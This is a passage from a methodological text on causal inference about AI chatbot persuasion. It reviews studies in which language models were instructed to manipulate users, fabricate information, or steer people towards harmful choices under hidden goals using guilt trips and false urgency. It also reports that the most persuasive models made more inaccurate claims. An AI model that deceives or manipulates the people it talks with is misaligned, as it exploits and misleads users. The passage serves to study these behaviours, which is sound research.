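Political candidates adapt their tactics much as chatbots do. They attack more when they are polling badly, and their attacks then affect the polls. Blackwell (2013), in *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science*, adapted these methods from biostatistics to study negative advertising in US elections for senator and governor. Polls correspond to the user's replies, so controlling for them and leaving them out would both bias the estimate.

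Blackwell's *Estimating dynamic treatment regimes*, an early poster on the project, compares the approaches on 68 races from 2000 and 2002. An extra week of negative advertising seemed to add 0.37 percentage points to the Democratic vote share when the analysis adjusted for confounders such as polls, 0.87 when it did not, and 0.91 when it used weighting. The weighted estimate is again outside the range of the other two, but with standard errors of about 0.25, the gap between 0.87 and 0.91 means little. The estimates for the strategy of answering an opponent's attack with another within three weeks were 4.9, 7.6 and 9.1 points, in the same order.

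The published article used elections from 2000 to 2006 and concluded that negative advertising helps non-incumbents. That result has proved fragile. Zhou and Wodtke reanalysed the last five weeks of 114 Democratic candidates' campaigns, calculating the weights in three ways. The table gives the effect on vote share, in percentage points, of one more week in which over 10% of a candidate's advertising was negative.

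| Source of the weights | Nonincumbents | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | +1.22 | −1.82 |
| Covariate balancing | +0.78 | −2.03 |
| Residual balancing | +0.28 | −2.08 |

The harm to incumbents survives every method. The benefit to nonincumbents is statistically distinguishable from zero only with the ordinary weights.

Nobody knows the true probability that a candidate would attack in a given week, so researchers have to guess a formula for it. Imai and Ratkovic, in *Robust Estimation of Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, note that the weights multiply these estimates week by week, so errors carry through. They devised the covariate balancing method, which chooses weights that make candidates with different strategies more alike. In their own analysis of the five weeks, this method made the candidates more comparable than logistic regression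 did on over 78% of the checks.

Campaigns may act on information that researchers never see, such as private polls, and a better formula would not correct for this. Marginal structural models assume that there are no such unobserved confounders. In *The Effect of Political Advertising after Citizen's United*, Blackwell and Yamauchi (2024) treat this assumption as a drawback of the models and try to adjust for violations of it.

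### Counsellors' tendencies

In their study of text-message crisis counsellors, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a counsellor with a certain tendency, such as writing more positively, would get better results than another counsellor with the same clients. This let them avoid modelling each decision. Their data came from 4,861 counsellors who had each taken at least 80 conversations.

Counsellors who work at different times meet different clients. 28% of conversations at the morning peak involved suicidal thoughts, compared with 22% in the afternoon. But within a shift, the service assigns clients to counsellors at random, so the researchers compared counsellors only within the same three-month period, day of the week and six-hour block.

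Another problem is that clients influence how counsellors behave. Counsellors say "you're welcome" after a client thanks them, so the phrase will be associated with satisfied clients even if it has no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each counsellor's behaviour in one set of conversations and the outcomes in another. A grateful client in the first set cannot affect the outcomes in the second, so any remaining link between behaviour and outcomes must come from something lasting about the counsellor.

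The lasting trait behind the result may not be the measured behaviour. A counsellor who writes positively may also be quicker or more experienced, so a service can use the result to decide who should take more conversations, but not to conclude that other counsellors should copy the style. Zhang and colleagues say that using such findings for training raises further difficulties.

Persuasion researchers could do the same with many versions of a chatbot, by measuring each version's use of guilt in half of its conversations and its persuasiveness in the other half. They would learn which kind of version persuades, but not which tactic is responsible. They would also need far more versions than most studies include.

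### Replaying the chatbot's choices

With a language model, researchers do not have to guess a formula for the choice of tactic, because they can run the choice again. A model generates each reply from its context, which consists of its instructions, the transcript so far and any data about the user that the system supplies. It calculates probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and a random number generator picks among them. Let H be the context, ε the random draws, f the model at fixed settings, and g the rule for labelling tactics:

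reply = f(H, ε)

tactic = g(reply)

A user's stubbornness can affect H through what the user types, but it cannot affect ε. Among conversations with the same context, the tactic is therefore unrelated to stubbornness and to everything else about the user, whether or not anyone measured it:

Y(a₁, a₂, …) ⊥ tactic, given H

This is the assumption that weighting needs about unmeasured confounders, and here it follows from how the software works.

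Researchers can estimate the assignment probability, which is the chance that the chatbot would use a given tactic at that point, by restoring the saved context, generating 200 new replies and labelling them. If 160 contain a guilt appeal, the probability was about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.03. They repeat this for every message and use the estimates to calculate the weights.

Long transcripts would be very hard to adjust for without resampling. No two are identical, so researchers cannot compare users who had the same conversation, and a summary such as "the user objected" may omit the phrase that prompted the guilt appeal. Resampling uses the full text and reduces it to the one number the weights require.

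The argument is a derivation, and none of the persuasion studies described so far estimated these probabilities. Researchers can still check one of its consequences. Among messages with an estimated probability of 0.3, about 30% of the replies that users actually received should contain the tactic. If 50% do, there is a problem with the saved context, the model or the labels. Estimating the probabilities would require many new replies, but not a prohibitive number. At 200 new replies per message, a study as large as Google DeepMind's, with about 6,700 conversations of at least five replies each, would need at least 6.7 million.

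The chatbot's first reply is a special case because the user's opening message comes before any treatment and can serve as a pre-treatment characteristic. If the plain and manipulative chatbots also use independent random draws, even the cross-world part of sequential ignorability holds, and researchers could estimate natural effects for the tactic in that reply. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser developed an estimator for natural effects that combines models of the outcome, the mediator and the condition, and works if any two of the three are correct. Randomization supplies the model of the condition, and resampling supplies the model of the mediator, which here is the tactic, so the estimate would still be valid if the outcome model were wrong.

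### Where resampling runs into trouble

Resampling shows how likely the chatbot was to use a tactic, but it can't add variation that was missing from the original conversations. If the chatbot always appeals to guilt after a certain kind of objection, there are no users who made that objection and didn't receive the appeal to compare with those who did. When sampling is deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1, so the method can't be used.

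Very small probabilities cause nearly as much trouble. A user who met a tactic despite having only a 0.01 probability of meeting it should get a weight of 100, so a few such users can dominate the result. That probability will also be poorly estimated, since 13% of samples of 200 replies would not contain the tactic at all. In simulations by Zhou and Wodtke, ordinary weighting became more biased as the confounders became better predictors of the treatment. A chatbot that adapts very consistently to its users would increase the bias in the same way.

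Adjustment is even harder for long conversations. McClean and Díaz (2025) note that studies of treatments over time often compare courses of treatment that some people could never have followed. Without manipulative instructions, 8.8% of the DeepMind chatbot's replies contained a manipulative cue. If replies were independent, only one conversation in 190,000 would have such a cue in each of its first five replies. With manipulative instructions, the figure would be one in 390. No existing dataset could show what happens when a chatbot that rarely manipulates does so in every reply.

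A more modest question avoids much of this problem. Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, estimate what would happen if a feature became somewhat more or less common. They multiply its odds by a chosen number δ, which changes a probability p to:

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

Doubling the odds raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.18 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the analysis doesn't require the chatbot to do something it never does. Nakamura and colleagues apply the formula to probabilities based on what happened earlier in a video. If researchers applied it to resampled probabilities for each message, doubling the odds would give every message a weight between one half and two.

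Replies with a guilt appeal also differ in other ways from replies without one. Suppose that, in the same context, 20% of replies with guilt include a statistic, compared with 70% of those without. If a statistic adds 4 points and guilt adds nothing, guilt will appear to reduce persuasion by 2 points. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, and Nakamura and colleagues both recognise that randomly assigning whole texts or videos has the same limitation. In campaign videos, for example, candidates tend to appear in the more positive segments.

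Researchers can count the statistics in the resampled replies and estimate a probability for each combination of tactics, but they can't list every feature of a text. The uncorrected estimate is still useful to a developer considering a filter that discards any reply containing guilt and draws another from the same context. The weighted average for conversations without guilt estimates how persuasive the filtered chatbot would be, including the effect of any extra statistics in the replacement replies.

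Companies update and retire their models, and a newer version may have a different probability of making a guilt appeal, so it is safest to resample during the experiment. The saved context must include hidden instructions and any stored memories about the user. If the service sent some messages to a different model because of information missing from the record, that information could again be a confounder. The LLM judge should see only the context and the reply it is labelling. Its mistakes will still blur what counts as a guilt appeal, but they won't depend on whether the user was later persuaded.

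### How much confounding would change the answer?

When researchers cannot resample, they can still do a sensitivity analysis. For the mediation recipe, Imai and colleagues use a parameter called ρ (rho). It is the correlation between the variation in guilt that the first regression fails to explain and the variation in belief change that the second fails to explain. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The data cannot reveal its true value, but for any assumed value the indirect effect is:

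(a·σ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here a is the effect of the condition on guilt. Among users in the same condition, belief change has standard deviation σ₁, guilt has standard deviation σ₂, and the two have correlation r.

In the earlier example of a chatbot that used more guilt on resistant users, the recipe gave an indirect effect of −1 when the truth was 2. If the random noise in belief change also has a variance of 1, r is −0.29 and the formula gives these results:

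| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 |
| −0.29 | 0 |
| −0.50 | 0.9 |
| −0.67 | 2.0 |

The estimated effect disappears at ρ = −0.29, the breakdown value. In this model the breakdown value always equals r, so it takes no extra work to find. The true ρ in the example is −0.67, well past that point, but a researcher could not tell this from the data alone.

A correlation between two sets of unexplained variation is hard to judge, so Imai and colleagues also express it in terms of a single hidden confounder. ρ² equals the share of the unexplained variation in guilt that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the same share for belief change. For ρ to reach −0.29, receptivity would have to account for 29% of each, or for 10% of one and 83% of the other. In the example, it accounts for 50% of one and 90% of the other.

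A report should give the breakdown value with its sign and explain what kind of confounding would produce it. In this example, the estimated effect of −1 would disappear at ρ = −0.29 and become positive at more negative values. ρ would be negative if the chatbot used more guilt on people who were harder to persuade. This is the most likely kind of confounding, and it threatens the result. The report should also give the value of ρ at which the confidence interval first includes zero, which is usually closer to zero than the breakdown value. Comparing the hidden confounder with a measured characteristic helps readers judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. If users' initial ratings account for 20% of the variation in both guilt and belief change, a hidden confounder that accounts for 29% of each is plausible.

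The sensitivity analysis based on ρ does not cover confounders caused by the treatment, so sequences of tactics need a different one. Blackwell's article includes a sensitivity analysis for treatments that change over time.

### Can the data reveal confounding?

Under further assumptions, data can sometimes show that sequential ignorability fails. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2024), in *Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models*, propose a test that requires one variable that shifts the treatment (here, the condition) and another that shifts the mediator (the tactic). Each must affect the outcome only through what it shifts. If the tactic is unconfounded, the variable that shifts it should be unrelated to the outcome among users with the same condition and tactic.

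The earlier guilt example shows how the test can detect confounding. One set of instructions produced guilt appeals for 10% of receptive users and 60% of resistant ones, and another produced them for 5% and 20%. Suppose the instructions have no other effect, and each set is used with 1,000 receptive and 1,000 resistant users. Among users who got no guilt appeal, 37.7% change their belief with the first set and 31.7% with the second. The rates differ because most resistant users got guilt appeals under the first set, so a larger share of the users who got none were receptive. A researcher could detect this confounding from the gap without having measured receptivity.

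But the researcher would not know what was wrong, because instructions that also changed the chatbot's tone could produce the same gap. Huber and colleagues' test checks jointly that the extra variables affect the outcome only through the treatment and mediator and that the treatment and mediator are unconfounded, so a failure doesn't show which condition is false. Passing is reassuring only if the sample is large enough and biases have not happened to cancel out. In their simulations, the test worked well with several thousand observations or more. They also applied it to Slovak data on a sequence of programmes for jobseekers and found no violation. Passing the test supports estimates of controlled direct effects, but natural effects need somewhat stronger conditions than it can check.

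## Evidence from randomized instructions

Adjusting transcript data can use only the variation the chatbot happened to produce. Researchers can create their own variation by randomizing the model's instructions. For example, they might add a line about guilt appeals to one chatbot's instructions but not another's, randomly assign users to the two chatbots, and compare the outcomes.

This is an encouragement design, because it randomizes a push towards a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. A chatbot with the extra line may have no occasion to make a guilt appeal in some conversations, and a chatbot without it may make one anyway.

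### The effect of the instruction

Random assignment is enough to measure how the instruction affects belief, as long as the comparison includes everyone assigned to each version. Dropping the conversations in which the chatbot did not follow its instructions could reintroduce confounding, because whether it follows them may depend on the user.

People who leave before giving a final opinion cause a similar problem. In the largest experiments of this kind, Hackenburg and colleagues lost 1.7% to 3.5% of participants after assignment, and the losses differed somewhat between conditions. Their main results hardly changed when they used participants' starting opinions in place of the missing final ones.

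A developer can use the effect of the instruction to predict what deleting the instruction would do, but this effect may differ from the effect of guilt appeals.

### From the instruction to the tactic

To estimate the effect of the tactic, researchers divide the instruction's effect on the outcome by its effect on how often the tactic occurs. In the earlier example of receptive and resistant users, each guilt appeal added 5 points to the chance of a belief change, and the chatbot with manipulative instructions made more appeals than the plain one. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, the results are:

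| | Manipulative instructions | Plain instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who got a guilt appeal | 35% | 12.5% | 22.5 points |
| Users who changed their belief | 31.75% | 30.625% | 1.125 points |

effect of the tactic = 1.125 / 0.225 = 5 points

This answer is correct, and getting it did not require the researcher to measure receptivity. Comparing transcripts with and without guilt appeals under the manipulative instructions gave −17 points.

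The division is valid only under the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instruction affects the outcome only through the tactic. In potential-outcomes notation, Y(1,m) must equal Y(0,m) for every m. A user who would get a guilt appeal from both chatbots, or from neither, would then hold the same belief either way, so the whole difference in outcomes must come from users whose exposure to guilt appeals depends on the chatbot.

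If the instruction has some other effect on belief, the ratio is wrong by a predictable amount:

ratio = true effect + (effect through other routes) / (effect of the instruction on the tactic)

Suppose the manipulative instructions also make the chatbot sound more confident, and this adds 1 point to the rate of belief change. The ratio becomes 2.125 / 0.225, or 9.4 points, which is 4.4 points too high. The error would be larger if the instruction had changed the use of guilt less. Recruiting more participants does not reduce this error. Random assignment does not prevent it either, because the instruction can still change several of the chatbot's behaviours at once.

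Even when the exclusion restriction holds, the ratio measures the effect only on users whose exposure the instructions changed. In the example, the instructions changed exposure to guilt for 5% of receptive users and 40% of resistant ones, so resistant users count eight times as much. If a guilt appeal had an effect of 13 points on receptive users and 5 on resistant ones, the ratio would be 5.9, although the average across all users would be 9. The instructions must also not reduce any user's exposure to the tactic. A chatbot following a fixed script might skip a guilt appeal that it would otherwise have made, and the effect on that user would then be subtracted instead of added when calculating the ratio.

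### Eight instructions for political persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues published their study in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments included 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Most of them discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 before and afterwards.

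For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts:

- **Information:** present plenty of facts and evidence
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the user's views before arguing
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the user's own moral values
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar people
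- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques found in British parliamentary debates
- **Mega:** choose freely from descriptions of all the strategies above
- **Basic:** be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy specified

The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. In direct comparisons of the two prompts, averaged across the experiments, the gap was 2.29 points (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

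These are effects of instructions, and the large samples establish them very well for the models and issues in the study. They may not carry over to other models. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a similar prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive and GPT-5 less persuasive.

These results also don't rank the strategies themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that storytelling or deep canvassing might work better when a person does it, for instance because people see AI as less empathic. A poor result for the storytelling prompt could mean that stories don't persuade people or that the models told bad stories.

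### Why the researchers averaged by prompt

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each prompt. They compared these averages rather than individual conversations because users can influence the number of claims in a conversation by asking questions, raising objections or stopping after two turns. They had assigned the prompts at random, so the groups of users who received each prompt differed only by chance.

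A hypothetical example shows what this achieves. Suppose each claim moves a user's opinion by 0.3 points. Without any claims, receptive users would move 12 points and resistant users 4. Resistant users argue for longer, so they hear four more claims than receptive users do.

| Prompt and type of user | Claims | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling, receptive | 4 | 13.2 |
| Storytelling, resistant | 8 | 6.4 |
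| Information, receptive | 12 | 15.6 |
| Information, resistant | 16 | 8.8 |

Within either prompt, four extra claims go with 6.8 points less opinion change, so each claim seems to reduce opinion change by 1.7 points. If the two types are equally common, the storytelling prompt averages 6 claims and 9.8 points of opinion change, and the information prompt averages 14 claims and 12.2 points. Dividing the 2.4-point difference between prompts by the 8 extra claims gives the correct effect, an increase of 0.3 points per claim.

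This averaging removes confounding by the user but not by the prompt. If the information prompt also made the model sound more authoritative, and that added a point, the same calculation would give 3.4 / 8, or 0.43 points per claim.

### Do the claims do the persuading?

In the real data, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

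The correlation is so uncertain because the researchers used only eight prompts. They repeated these in four rounds of conversations, which gives 32 averages, but the averages still come from eight sets of instructions. Having tens of thousands of participants makes each average precise but doesn't increase the number of prompts.

The slope looks much more certain, perhaps partly because the information prompt always produced the most claims. When seven points are close together and one is far away, a fitted line cannot tilt much without missing the distant point. The estimate therefore depends heavily on that one prompt, and on whether it differed from the rest in any other way that affects persuasion.

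The prompts differed in more than the number of claims they produced. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the others. A model that follows the deep canvassing prompt also spends its early turns asking about the user's views, which leaves fewer turns for arguments of any kind. The number of claims may therefore partly reflect how much of the conversation the model spent arguing.

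The same study allows a test of the exclusion restriction, because the researchers randomized how replies were selected as well as prompts. In some conversations, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict opinion change, then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased both the number of claims and persuasion, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as further evidence that claims matter.

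However, if claims were the only route to persuasion, and one claim were worth about as much as another, the points gained per claim should be similar however the researchers produced the extra claims. They were not:

| What the researchers varied | Extra claims | Extra opinion change | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Differs by prompt | Differs by prompt | 0.30 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 1.15 | 2.32 | 2.0 |
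| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | 0.32 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would add 0.35 points, or 15% of what the reward model added to the open-source models. The rest must have come from something else. Extra claims could explain the whole effect only if each were worth 2 points, but then the 5.6 claims in the average conversation would have moved opinion by 11 points, more than the 9.4 observed. The reward model may have picked better claims, or replies that were more persuasive for reasons unrelated to facts. The last row is less certain than the one above it because its increase of 0.32 claims was on the edge of statistical significance.

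Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference between all their conditions the number of claims could explain. They first predicted the average number of claims in each combination of experiment, model, training method, prompt and personalization. They then checked how much this prediction improved a forecast of people's final opinions. Let R² be the share of the variation in final opinions that a forecast accounts for. Their figure is in effect:

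share explained = (R² with predicted claims − R² without) / (highest achievable R² − R² without)

The "without" forecast uses only each person's starting opinion and the experiment they were in. The highest achievable R² comes from a forecast that also includes a direct prediction of the opinion change in each condition. By this measure, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for release.

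"Explained" here means predicted. If every change that added claims also made the writing clearer, clarity would explain just as large a share. This is plausible because the conditions include different models. Among open-source models with the same later training, a model built with ten times as much computation was 1.83 points more persuasive, and more capable models may well both make more claims and argue better. The 44% therefore doesn't mean that persuasion would fall by 44% if the claims were removed.

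There is still a good case that information matters. The information prompt was the most persuasive by a clear margin, and the pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the number of claims with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite studies of persuasion between people that found messages with more information were more persuasive. The evidence for the estimate of 0.30 points per claim is much weaker, because the estimate combines the effect of a claim with the effects of everything else that varied between the prompts. Experiments that forbid factual claims test their role more directly.

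### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

The most persuasive prompts and models tended to be less accurate, so false claims might explain some of the persuasion. A false claim can be more striking than a true one, and a model that invents evidence can always produce more.

To test whether inaccurate claims make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made conversations more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely to be a by-product of the push for persuasion than a cause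 of persuasion.

The experiment gives no sign that lying increased persuasion, but it was a weak test because the instruction to fabricate raised inaccuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. The best estimate of the effect is slightly below zero. However, a calculation from the reported p-values shows that the gain could be as large as about 0.12 points of persuasion for each extra percentage point of inaccuracy. At that rate, the 16-point drop in accuracy that GPT-4o showed under the information prompt would add 1.9 points of persuasion, most of the prompt's average advantage. The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful gain from lying on a larger scale.

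### Two sets of instructions to manipulate

The same calculation works for Google DeepMind's two sets of instructions. In the public policy conversations of Akbulut and colleagues, the manipulative instructions raised the cue rate by 21.5 percentage points. Among opponents, 263 of 536 flipped with these instructions and 232 of 508 flipped without them, a difference of 3.4 points.

effect of cues = 3.4 / 0.215 ≈ 16 points

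Taken literally, the estimate implies that a model that used a manipulative cue in every reply would flip 16 percentage points more opponents than a model that never used one. But the same division turns the 95% confidence interval for the 3.4 points, −2.7 to 9.5, into −12 to 44 points. For comparison, the model without manipulative instructions flipped 14 points more opponents than the flip cards did. The data are therefore consistent with manipulative cues substantially reducing persuasion, having no effect, or having three times the effect of an entire conversation. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate would require about 32 times as many opponents, or about 33,000 people.

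Even that study would only estimate the ratio precisely, and the ratio may not measure the effect of cues. The instructions for the other model also ruled out deception, so part of any difference could come from lies. A lie about the cost of a policy, for example, need not involve guilt, fear or any other cue on the list.

The health conversations provide evidence that the manipulative instructions changed more than the model's use of manipulation. With the instructions, 55.1% of opponents flipped, compared with 40.7% without them, a difference far too large to be chance. Participants also rated the model with manipulative instructions as more knowledgeable (3.32 against 2.78 on a five-point scale), more helpful (3.16 against 2.71) and less repetitive. Appeals to guilt and fear are unlikely to make a chatbot seem more knowledgeable. The instructions may have made its replies livelier and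 less limited to repeating the supplied information. Akbulut and colleagues measured cue rates only for public policy, so nobody can calculate a ratio for health, but the ratings suggest that it would be misleading.

Small changes to the assumptions move the public policy estimate a long way:

| Assumption | Estimated effect of cues |
|---|---|
| Only cues differ, and the cue rates are correct | 16 points |
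| The LLM judge makes the errors assumed in the earlier example | 14 points |
| The instructions raised the cue rate by 30 points among opponents | 11 points |
| Freedom to deceive flips 2% more opponents by itself | 7 points |
| Freedom to deceive flips 3.4% more opponents by itself | 0 points |

In the second row, the true difference in cue rates is 24.2 points instead of 21.5. The judge's errors exaggerate the effect of cues here, unlike in a comparison of labelled transcripts, because they make the difference in cue rates look smaller than it was. The third row matters because only opponents could flip, but the published cue rates cover everyone in the public policy conversations, including people who already agreed with the model.

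The ratio also combines eight different cues into one tactic, although their effects may partly cancel out. It describes the mix of cues that this model used with these instructions, and a model with a different mix could get a different result.

### A manipulative agent with and without a list of tactics

A smaller trial comes closer to varying the tactics alone. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first gave neutral help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

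Each person worked through three imaginary decisions, either about purchases such as a fitness tracker or about emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option:

| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
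|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial results, but the pattern is the same.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm and that sophisticated tactics add little. The first claim is well supported, since a hidden goal raised harmful choices by about 30 points in both settings. The second claim infers the effect of tactics from the effect of instructions, so it needs evidence that the agent behaved differently when its instructions included the list of tactics.

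The list of tactics may not have changed the agent's behaviour much. Both manipulative agents scored 100 points for getting a person to choose the target option and 50 for any other harmful one. Both had information about the person's personality and were instructed to think about the person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o had probably learned about guilt trips and false urgency in training, so it could have used them without a list. The paper's breakdown of tactics covers only the agent with the list, so it doesn't show how often the other agent used them. If both used the tactics about equally often, the trial would find little or no difference between the agents, however powerful the tactics were. An estimate of the tactics' effect would then divide a near-zero difference in outcomes by a near-zero difference in tactic use.

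The breakdown also shows that the agent with the list rarely used some tactics. Guilt trips appeared in 2.4% of its replies about financial decisions and 5.1% of those about emotional ones, while flattering or pleasing the user was far more common. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effect of guilt trips, whatever it shows about the list as a whole.

The groups were also small. Judging by the percentages, each manipulative agent advised 38 people on a total of 114 financial decisions. Even if those decisions were independent, the list's effect on harmful choices could have been anything from a 14-percentage-point reduction to an 11-point increase. In the same conversations, people's ratings of the target option shifted more with the list than without it in financial decisions, but less in emotional ones.

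The list may also have made people more suspicious of the agent. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent with the list (11 people) mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% (5 people) of those who talked to the agent without it. These numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance. But if explicit tactics make an agent more persuasive and also make its motive easier to notice, the two effects could cancel out and produce the near-identical rates of harmful choices.

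## Evidence from removing or isolating one ingredient

Giving a model a list of tactics may change little if it would use them anyway, as may have happened in Sabour and colleagues' trial. Researchers can instead remove a single tactic, such as citing statistics, or a broader behaviour, such as tailoring every reply to the user. Some people talk to an ordinary persuasive chatbot and others to one instructed to avoid that tactic or behaviour, and the researchers compare how much each group's opinions change.

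If banning an ingredient makes the chatbot less persuasive, either the ingredient mattered or something that disappeared with it did. If persuasion doesn't fall, the ingredient may have had no effect, the chatbot may have found a substitute, or the ban may not have removed the ingredient.

### What a ban measures

In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) worked out the logic for surveys about US Supreme Court nominees. Democrats who don't know a nominee's party are more likely to support a Black nominee than a white one. They might care about race itself, or assume that the Black nominee is a fellow Democrat. To find out, researchers can tell a random half of respondents the nominee's party. Among 583 Democrats, the advantage of Black nominees shrank when the survey stated the party, and Acharya and colleagues conclude that assumptions about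 party explain most of the advantage.

A ban on facts works in a similar way, because it replaces whatever amount of the ingredient would have occurred naturally with a fixed amount, zero. Acharya and colleagues call the resulting drop the eliminated effect. It is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the condition with the ingredient fixed for everyone:

eliminated effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] − E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

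Y(1,0) is a person's rating after talking with a chatbot that cannot use the ingredient. Each of the four averages comes from a randomly assigned group, so researchers can estimate the eliminated effect by subtraction, without assuming sequential ignorability. They must still assume that the ban affects belief only by changing the ingredient (an exclusion restriction).

In return for the weaker assumption, they get a less specific answer:

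eliminated effect = natural indirect effect + interaction

The interaction is the natural direct effect minus the controlled direct effect. The design estimates only the sum of the interaction and the natural indirect effect, whereas mediation analysis can separate them if sequential ignorability holds. The two can cancel out, so an eliminated effect of zero doesn't prove that both are zero.

Miles's warning against calling this remainder an indirect effect still applies. Acharya and colleagues follow it by counting both parts of the remainder as evidence about the mechanism. A developer deciding whether to remove a behaviour usually wants the sum of the two anyway.

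If the comparison group never encounters the ingredient, the interaction is zero and there is no need to separate the two parts. The eliminated effect is then the ordinary chatbot's average result minus the restricted chatbot's.

### Election conversations without facts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) includes the best-known test of barring an AI from using facts. In the paper's first experiment, 2,306 Americans had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Afterwards, the two groups' average preferences differed by about 3 points on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

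The researchers then ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The AI argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. The researchers normally instructed it to be polite, positive and fact-based. For a random group of participants in each country, they instead forbade it to use specific facts or persuade by reasoning, and encouraged analogies and metaphors.

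| | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, all conditions | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap between the two AIs' groups, ordinary instructions | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Gap when the AI could not use facts | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Fall (95% confidence interval) | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |
| Share of the gap removed | 59% | 78% |

The shares are imprecise, with intervals of roughly 33% to 84% for Canada and 53% to 103% for Poland when calculated from the published standard errors. The results for voting intentions were weaker. In Canada, the ban cut the effect on intended votes for Poilievre from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9, but the drop in the effect for Carney could have been due to chance. The same is true of both drops in the effect on first-round voting intentions in Poland.

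The gap in the table compares people who heard from opposing AIs, so it combines the effects of both. Both AIs could use facts under the ordinary instructions. If they used them about equally, people heard about the same number of facts from either AI, and the natural indirect effect through the number of facts was close to zero. Nearly all of the 5.9 points in Canada would then be interaction, meaning that facts made each AI better at persuading people to support its own candidate. Even a perfectly conducted mediation analysis with the number of facts as the mediator could have suggested that facts played no part.

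Lin and colleagues modelled their ban on an experiment by Costello and colleagues, who had found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among people who seemed firmly committed to them. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 not to use facts or evidence, it used many more stories and metaphors and was ineffective at changing people's minds, according to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the election paper's published peer review file. This makes it less likely that the election results were peculiar to two campaigns, but the two bans had much the same wording, so both have the weaknesses of that wording.

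### A referee asks for randomized strategies

The first version of the election paper relied on correlations between changes in preference and ratings of how far the AI had used each of 27 persuasion strategies, and it contained no bans. In the US experiment, more persuasive conversations tended to be polite, rich in evidence and responsive to the participant's arguments.

One referee objected that observing which strategies the AI used gave only correlational evidence, and asked for "a fully randomized design of distinct strategy prompts". Lin and colleagues replied with the Canadian and Polish experiments, which they called "knock-out" experiments. These met the objection only in part, because they randomized bans on facts and on personalization, while the evidence on other strategies, including politeness, remained correlational.

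They had already recognized this problem with one strategy, "address objections", and left it off their list because its use depends on whether the participant objects, which probably also indicates how likely that person is to change their mind. The same reasoning applies to some strategies that stayed on the list. For example, an AI has more to respond to when a participant explains their views at length, and people who do so may be more or less open to persuasion than others.

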